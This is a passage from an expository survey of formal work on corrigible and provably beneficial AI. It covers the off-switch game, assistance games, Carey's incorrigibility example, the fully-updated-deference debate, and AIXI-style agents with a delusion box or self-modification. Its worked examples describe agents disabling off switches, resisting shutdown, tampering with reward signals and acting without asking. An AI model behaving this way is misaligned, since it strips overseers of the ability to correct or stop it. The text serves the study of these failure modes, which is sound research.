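- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ;
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which determines how much later rewards count.

At the start, the person learns θ and the robot doesn't. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The person's policy can depend on θ and the history of the game, while the robot's can depend only on the history. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach the robot, so the designers don't have to add either as a goal.

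In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and all values are equally likely at the start. The person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

### Reduction to a planning problem

Finding the best pair of policies for two players who each know something the other doesn't is extremely hard in general. Each player has to consider everything the other may have seen, and the running time of known algorithms can grow doubly exponentially. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

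Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can turn any assistance game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent can't see the whole state. The agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. In the example, the rule might be to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher. If the coordinator then sees the person make two staples, it knows that θ is below 1/3.

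The hidden state of this problem is the pair of s and θ, so there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives each value. The robot doesn't need to remember how it reached that belief.

The reduced problem can still be very difficult because there are so many rules to choose from. If the person has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Because the person knows everything relevant, her best action for a given robot plan can be found separately for each θ, without comparing whole rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used this to remove the exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. More recently, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats the robot as uncertain for one step and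 fully informed afterwards. This is usually too optimistic, but it is exact if both players can work out independently which action stands for which goal.

### Why experts can teach poorly

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person demonstrates a task as well as she can. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Under that assumption, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92.

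She could instead make one of each, which is worth only 1. If the robot takes this to mean that she values both about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. They get 51 in total, and giving up 0.02 at the start gains her 4.1 later.

Making staples is worth 92 × (1 − θ) in total and the mixed choice is worth 51, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this game to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best response to a robot that expects one.

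They also simulated a robot that had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator visited other valuable areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better on all three of the paper's measures with instructive demonstrations. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how people teach.

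### The off-switch theorem

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same idea to Omohundro's worry that a machine will resist being turned off. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot knows only how likely its possible values are. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
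- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Let E stand for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The robot has to compare

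- acting at once, worth E[U];
- switching off, worth 0;
- deferring, worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her, so deferring is never worse. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

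Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers, the person blocks the action whenever it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. This gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Gain from deferring |
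|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain that its action is good gains nothing by deferring, because the person can't tell it anything new. Even a 1% chance that she blocks the action by mistake would lower the value of deferring from 10 to 9.9, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

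The robot has a reason to defer only because the human's decision depends on U. If the switch instead went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2, so the robot would act at once. The robot therefore treats being switched off by a person differently from being shut down by accident. Earlier work on the shutdown problem had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

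A robot made as uncertain as possible would be safe but useless. If it has ten possible actions and no idea which is good, it will usually propose a bad one and the person will switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that overconfident robots will be hard to correct, that underconfident ones will be ineffective, and that extra uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more options.

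### What was proved and what was hoped

The off-switch theorem is a small version of the guarantee Russell wanted. On average, a person does at least as well with a robot that defers as with one that is switched off, however good the robot is at calculating. The reduction to a POMDP and the result about expert demonstrations are also theorems.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ends with the hope that designers will build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but it contains no theorem about such convergence. The reduction finds the best pair of policies for players who can coordinate beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow her policy.

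Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered the off-switch game as a stand-in for situations with many people and machines, long interactions and deception, and they believed its main lesson would carry over. The proof covers one decision by one robot and assumes that the person's answer is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn U from her emails, it might disable its switch, read them and then decide. In the example, this would also be worth 6, so the robot would have no reason to leave the switch alone. They pointed this out themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats the assumption as a condition for deference.

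Learning alone has a similar effect. If a robot's confidence rises from 60% to 99% after it watches the person for a year, its gain from deferring in the table falls from 4 to 0.1. This is harmless if the robot is right, but if its confidence is misplaced, its incentive to defer is weakest when the person most needs the switch.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the theorem applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximize a person's utility, and building one is an unsolved problem. The theorem assumes Russell's first principle, so it can't help establish that principle. A robot that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be very uncertain about human preferences and still have no reason to defer.

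Russell later used the term "provably beneficial" more broadly. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell applied it in February 2025 to AI systems whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees. That would include proofs unrelated to learning preferences.

### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

Other researchers later tested the assumptions of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lets the robot hold any beliefs and the human make any pattern of errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five summary numbers. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several robots and finds that the right kind of uncertainty makes them defer in some cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*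 (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which the robot can also cause its own shutdown.

The assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows is especially doubtful for very capable machines. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her AI assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

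| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it and gets 0. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she allows it. Her average payoff over both versions is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The person then knows that any code it asks about is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person, even though it wants exactly what she wants.

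Garber and colleagues proved that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make the decision alone. If the person has this knowledge, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. The original off-switch theorem is a special case of this result. If the assistant has this knowledge, it never needs to defer.

One might expect an assistant to defer more as the person learns more, but this isn't always true. In a variant of the example, there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

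| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by always deferring, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and defer only for type B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. Seeing the whole number makes it more useful for her to know that the code is type B, which the assistant signals by deferring only then. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

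Communication helps if there is enough of it. If the assistant in the first example could report the type of code, the human would run only compatible code, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always defer. But if the set of messages is still limited, enlarging it slightly can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one message turns an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

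By construction, the assistant's behavior in these games is best for the person according to the shared payoff. This behavior still worried Garber and colleagues because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, including being able to stop the machine. They assumed that both players share a payoff, that the person is rational, that there is only one round and that asking her does not lower the payoff. They note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result needs this last assumption. In the first table, a robot that is 99% confident gains only 0.1 by deferring, so it would act at once if asking lowered the payoff by 0.2. Garber and colleagues also left open how often real situations resemble their examples.

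### Guarantees that do not need uncertainty

Since uncertainty can disappear as a machine learns, some researchers looked for other reasons for it to defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting on its own and asking a person. Their goals may differ, but at every step each player's reward must be within κ of a shared component. If the AI does at least as well by acting in a given state as by asking, the person loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when it acts, where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the total can be at most 100, so the guarantee is useful, but only because it assumes that the AI's goals are already close to the person's.

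Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gave the agent a reason to defer that doesn't depend on what it believes about the person. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, in this order of importance:

1. It waits for approval instead of acting on its own or switching itself off.
2. It keeps the off switch working.
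3. It says only true things.
4. It avoids changes that close off future options.
5. It does its task well.

The weights are far enough apart that safety takes priority when the terms conflict. In the earlier example, the task is worth between −10 and +10, waiting counts as +1 and acting alone as −1. If the weights are 100 for waiting and 1 for the task, acting alone lowers the agent's score by 200 on the waiting term and can raise it by at most 20 on the task. The agent therefore defers even if it is certain that the action is good. Nayebi proved that every best policy in the one-round game with partial information defers, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone, whatever each side knows and however badly the person judges.

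An agent that always defers can still do harm if the person approves bad actions. Nayebi proved that being corrigible does not imply being beneficial, or vice versa. To show that the agent also benefits people, he assumed that the person switches it off whenever its action is worse in expectation than shutdown (vigilance), and that being off does not have negative value on average (caution).

Designers would probably have to train a system to estimate the five terms. Nayebi proved that in one round, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors in these estimates and in the agent's planning. He regarded making accurate estimates as an ordinary machine-learning problem and suggested, for example, measuring truthfulness by checking answers against retrieved facts. But most of the difficulty of alignment then lies in making these estimates accurate, because nobody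 has a reliable measure of whether a capable system is telling the truth or closing off people's options.

The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks because it applies only to agents that heavily discount future rewards. It requires each safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ. Under Nayebi's definitions, the smallest margin is less than w, the weight of the fourth term, while the quantity is more than 8w × γ/(1 − γ). The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Designers of learning agents often set γ to values such as 0.99.

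The guarantee of benefit over many rounds also requires the agent's expected task performance to be at least B in every round in which it breaks no rule, where B is the upper limit on what the task can be worth in any round. Its expected performance in those rounds must therefore equal B, and Nayebi's formula then allows no error. As stated, the theorem guarantees a benefit only if the agent makes no errors and always does its task perfectly.

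## What the beneficial-AI theorems assume about people

The off-switch theorem assumes that the person allows every good action and blocks every bad one. Real people make mistakes, so a robot that learns from them needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's behavior depends on what she wants. If the human model is wrong, the theorem is still true of the person the model describes, but it may not be true of the robot's owner. In the same way, the braking proof was still true of the dry floor.

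### A person who makes mistakes

In the earlier example, the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Suppose the person now makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. She lets a good action go ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot defers only if ε is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so it defers only if ε is below 0.05. With these payoffs, the limit on ε always equals the robot's chance of being wrong, so the robot defers only to a person it thinks makes fewer mistakes than it does.

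This is sensible if the robot judges both error rates correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But suppose the robot is 95% sure of actions that are good only 60% of the time, and the person errs one time in ten. The robot expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring, so it acts and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have brought 5.

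Researchers usually assume that people make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. They call such a person noisily rational. In the off-switch game, she lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how prone she is to error. If β is close to 0, she almost never errs, and if β is very large, she might as well flip a coin. With β = 5, she blocks an action worth +10 about 12% of the time and an action worth +1 about 45% of the time. In the example, a robot that is 60% sure defers to her if β is below about 25, but a robot that is 95% sure defers only if β is below about 3.4.

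Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from deferring is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average increase in her probability of allowing the action per unit of U, and c is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is the benefit of a decision that depends on U. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* objects that neither the bell curve nor this model of human error is typically realistic.

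A robot can also misunderstand a person who makes no mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers Rob, an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice turns the hotel down in the 10% of cases where she would dislike it. If Rob misreads her answer, taking yes for no or no for yes, with probability δ, asking is worth 40.5 − 41δ on average. Rob therefore books without asking if δ is more than about 1.2%.

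Neth also doubts that a machine would always choose to learn the answer. The theorem is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off on average. Good's result requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, but exact updating is computationally intractable. Designers might also prefer agents that give extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them.

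### Orders that the robot may ignore

Robots usually face more than one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, studies a noisily rational person who gives a robot an order in every round. The robot learns from her orders but may ignore them. An action's reward is a weighted sum of several features, such as speed and noise, and only the person knows the weights.

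Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of a person does at least as well for her on average as a robot that obeys every order, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. If she orders the quiet route nine times and then the fast one, with the same options each time, the tenth order was probably a mistake, and the robot can correct it. But the robot can do better than an obedient one only by disobeying. As it learns how much she values quiet and speed, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her.

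They then gave the robot wrong models. In one case, the robot had the wrong value of β, and the effect depended on how it learned. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make her past orders most probable. A wrong β multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor, which doesn't change its ranking of the actions, so it behaves as it would with the right β. The robot that does best with a correct model also starts with beliefs about the weights. For that robot, β determines how much her orders count relative to those beliefs, so a wrong value can change what it does.

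Missing features were more harmful. Suppose a robot judges room temperature by a single weight, so that warmer is either always better or always worse. If its owner can choose between 18, 20 and 22 °C, 20 °C is never the best choice unless the weight is zero, which makes all three equally good. A robot that has settled on a nonzero weight will overrule her whenever she asks for 20 °C. In simulations, robots that lacked features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but eventually learned the right weights.

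Milli and colleagues therefore proposed a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the first. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features almost always would. If the robot often would not have obeyed, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

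### An error that the person cannot correct

A person can't always make up for a faulty machine by giving it good orders. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which what a person wants depends on a number θ that only she knows, and that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

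The faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, which happens in 5% of games, the risky action loses her 50, and this lowers her average result by 2.5. The other games can add at most 1.45, so she would be better off without the machine. An off switch doesn't help her if the machine decides whether to obey it, because being switched off is worth 0 and the faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or more.

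Carey then hard-coded the machine to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the situation in which she can give the command, if it can. Designers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then a machine without the fault would shut down too. They could also offer it exactly the reward it expects from continuing. This works if avoiding the shutdown button reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly, for instance because the machine can use the button's hardware for another purpose.

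Carey's numbers make one rare case outweigh all the others, so the game shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common. Testing would probably catch a simple sign error. But mistakes in the machine's initial beliefs or its discount factor can have the same effect, and the test Milli and colleagues proposed would miss some errors. For example, a machine that can't tell two actions apart can predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then always take the worse action.

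Carey therefore wanted shutdown to depend only on a small module and on the machine having no incentive to remove or ignore it. Engineers could prove the module's code correct, as was done for the seL4 kernel. The lack of incentive is harder to establish because it concerns the rest of the machine, including the parts that may contain errors.

### Why behavior does not reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot find the right human model just by watching people, however long it watches. They described a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and contains all her biases. The machine observes only the behavior, p(R).

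For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behavior. If a woman makes coffee every morning, the possible explanations include these:

- She likes coffee and always does what is best for her.
- She hates coffee and always does what is worst for her.
- She doesn't want anything, and making coffee is just what she does.

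These explanations can predict the same behavior from her forever, so more observation can't tell them apart. In general, a rational agent with reward function R behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward function −R. A machine meant to help her should make coffee if she is rational and hide the beans if she is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without further assumptions, whatever the machine does, some reward function fits her behavior and gives the machine at least half of the largest possible loss.

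When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, because reversing the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions. The explanation in which the person wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little beyond the information that every explanation needs to produce the person's behavior.

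A realistic explanation would have to include the exact strength of each bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that such explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones, but stated this only as a conjecture. Their result about −R doesn't depend on that conjecture, but it does require a programming language in which reversing a function takes little code, which seems a mild condition.

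Despite this argument, it may still be possible to learn what people want, since people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation, and that designers could give a machine similar ones. A machine that assumes people usually do better for themselves than they would by acting at random can immediately reject the anti-rational explanation.

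This still leaves ordinary ambiguities, such as whether someone smokes because he wants to or because he can't stop. The machine could ask him, but his answer is also behavior, so interpreting it requires an assumption about when people describe their own wishes correctly. A proof that a machine benefits people therefore needs a premise about people that their behavior alone can't confirm.

Rationality doesn't always make a person's goals easier to infer. Someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee both start by boiling water, so a robot that sees only this step can't tell which drink a person wants, even if she is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that such a limit exists whenever the best actions for one goal are also best for another. A bias can sometimes make goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person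 avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, but an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger one, so a machine that knows she is an optimist can tell which reward she prefers.

### Learning how people err

Noisy rationality accounts for random errors but not systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A machine that wrongly attributes this to impatience may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

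Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their demonstrators were programs that moved around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were impatient, some over- or underestimated the chance of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's moves from the rewards, then used it in reverse to infer the rewards from the moves.

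Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar grids, and that either the machine knows the rewards on some grids or the demonstrator is close to optimal. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network could only approximate planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit, even when the machine knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. Better networks could reduce the errors, but real people are harder to learn from than programs with one bias each.

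Earlier experiments with assistance games were also limited in size, with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which are more like those people have when they use an assistant. Solving larger games makes the approach more practical, but the solution still helps a real user only to the extent that the human model describes that user accurately.

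Designers would also like to know how much a slightly wrong human model matters. Milli and colleagues' theorem about β covers one case, in which one type of robot tolerates any error in β and another doesn't. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the question more generally for inverse reinforcement learning in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats misspecification together with the problem that different rewards can lead to the same behavior.

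### When the machine has learned all it can

Yudkowsky objected that even a machine uncertain about human values will stop deferring to people once it has learned everything it can about those values. He called this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

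In the post's example, a machine thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Making the right thing is worth 1 and making the wrong thing is worth 0, so guessing now has an expected value of 1/3. If people switch the machine off, they will make what they want themselves, but less efficiently, which is worth perhaps 1/2. The machine therefore prefers being switched off to guessing. But it can also refuse to be switched off, find out what people want and then make it, which is worth almost 1.

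Refusing to be switched off is good for people if one of the machine's three theories about what they want is true. But if they want something else, and the machine initially gave that a probability of zero, no evidence can make the machine consider it. If people rush to the off switch when it starts making blue paperclips, it concludes only that they must want red paperclips or yellow staples.

Russell replied that a machine could be certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones. He expected a machine to start with weak beliefs, ask permission and act cautiously while it learned. Even if its beliefs excluded people's exact values, they might include a goal close enough to give people 99.9% of what they could have had. He thought this would probably still be far better than what people could achieve by themselves.

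Russell also argued that the off-switch theorem covers a machine that wants to keep observing. Observing is an action like any other, so the machine will propose it and let the person refuse, unless it is already certain what she will decide. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. But the theorem doesn't cover a machine that can also learn what she wants in other ways, such as from her emails.

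Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It can also foresee that point, so it has a reason to resist being switched off long before it gets there.

They also disagreed about how much designers gain by having a machine learn human values. The post points out that people's wishes conflict and change, so somebody has to decide in advance which of them count. Otherwise, a machine might act on what someone wishes on the worst day of their life. Russell replied that having the machine learn values is still progress, just as writing down an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is much better than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.

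Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he expected any rule people can currently state to lead to goals so far from human values that pursuing them would destroy everything people care about. People would need an off switch only if the rule were wrong, but a machine with even one wrong line in its rule would not let anyone correct it.

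The post concludes that the main question is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives some reason to think it could, because even complete knowledge of human behavior is consistent with several explanations, and the machine's choice among them depends on its initial assumptions. But the remaining errors might not be catastrophic. People go to great lengths to stay alive, so a machine would need a very strange model of them to conclude that they don't want to live. Yudkowsky offered no proof that every rule would fail catastrophically.

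But Russell's 99.9% is a measure of how well things turn out for people, and a small error in a human model can greatly change that outcome. In Carey's game, one wrong sign made a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54.

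## Theorems about interrupting and rewriting idealised learning agents

In the off-switch game, a robot lets a person stop it because it is unsure what she wants. Its obedience therefore depends on its model of her, which may be wrong. Other theorists looked for agents that accept correction regardless of what the agents believe about people. They studied idealised agents that maximise a reward or utility function, and asked when these agents would tamper with their reward, program or off switch.

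### AIXI

Many of these agents are based on AIXI, which Marcus Hutter set out in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. A program q of |q| bits starts with a weight of 2^−|q|, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI discards every program that doesn't reproduce what it has observed. If only two programs were left, one of 10 bits and one of 13, the shorter would have eight times the weight and a probability of 8/9.

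Let h be the history of actions and observations so far. As Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define it, AIXI takes the action a with the highest value v(ha), where

ξ(h) = Σ 2^−|q|, summed over all programs q that fit h,

v(ha) = Σ ξ(o | ha) × v(hao), summed over all possible observations o,

v(h) = r(h) + the highest v(ha) of any action a.

Here r(h) is the latest reward, and ξ(o | ha) is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that return o after a. The value of an action is thus the average total reward over a fixed number of steps after it, if the agent also acts as well as possible later.

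Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to test infinitely many programs, some of which run forever. Ring and Orseau studied such agents because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for reasoning about the limits of computable ones. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more practical reason, which is that equations let researchers find harmful behavior before anyone builds the system. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car waits for cyclists, but he expected future systems to learn models of the world that people can't understand, so designers couldn't add such detailed safeguards. Hibbard still thought ethical properties would be hard to prove, and proposed estimating and minimizing the probability of failure instead.

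### The delusion box

AIXI's definition places the agent outside the world, so the agent can't interfere with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box" that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. The agent can program the box as part of each action. The box stands for anything a real agent might do to its own sensors or to the hardware that delivers its reward.

An agent that maximizes reward will set the box to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step without using the box and believes with probability p that the box exists. Its expected reward per step is at least p if it uses the box and at most 0.5p + (1 − p) if it doesn't, because it can earn no more than 1 per step in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once p is above 2/3, if not earlier.

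Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would also use the box. One wants to reach a goal that it recognises by its observations, so it would have the box produce those observations. The other gets a point for each correct prediction, so it would have the box produce something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from signals that it wrote itself. They also noted that a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof, would still use the box.

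Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simple case, the code could only be the original program or a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. With the box set to 1, the original program gets the full reward for as long as it exists, so its best policy is to survive. They compared this to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world, so it could plan against anyone who tried to switch it off.

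They presented these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. The arguments also assume that the agent plans to obtain the reward signal itself. Neural network developers use rewards to adjust a network's weights during training, and the finished network may never receive another. Whether it would try to control the reward signal depends on what it has learned, which the equations don't describe.

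### Which agents want to rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined Omohundro's claim that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals. In the paper's model, each action also selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Whether the agent has an incentive to change itself depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

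| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Changes its utility function |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | May change itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a chess program that gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step by playing well and 0.1 if it stops trying to, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Playing well forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

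A hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and makes it. An ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before whether or not it makes the rewrite, so it values both options at 5 and may pick either. A realistic agent foresees that it would play badly after the rewrite. It judges that outcome by its current goal, so it values the rewrite at about 1 and refuses.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it later adopts also chooses the best actions by that original function. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so a new policy that would act worse in some situation that could arise next has a lower expected value than the current one, and the agent won't adopt it. Its next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies at every later step. *Model-based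 Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version for an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also holds if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

The proof assumes a perfectly rational agent, which finds the best policy with unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each change to itself would do. Everitt and colleagues regarded this as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach, but a system short of that limit may misjudge a change and damage itself, as the ignorant agent does. They also assumed that the agent's observations don't depend on how it modifies itself. This excludes worlds like the one with the coin-flipping predictor, who pays agents according to what they would have done.

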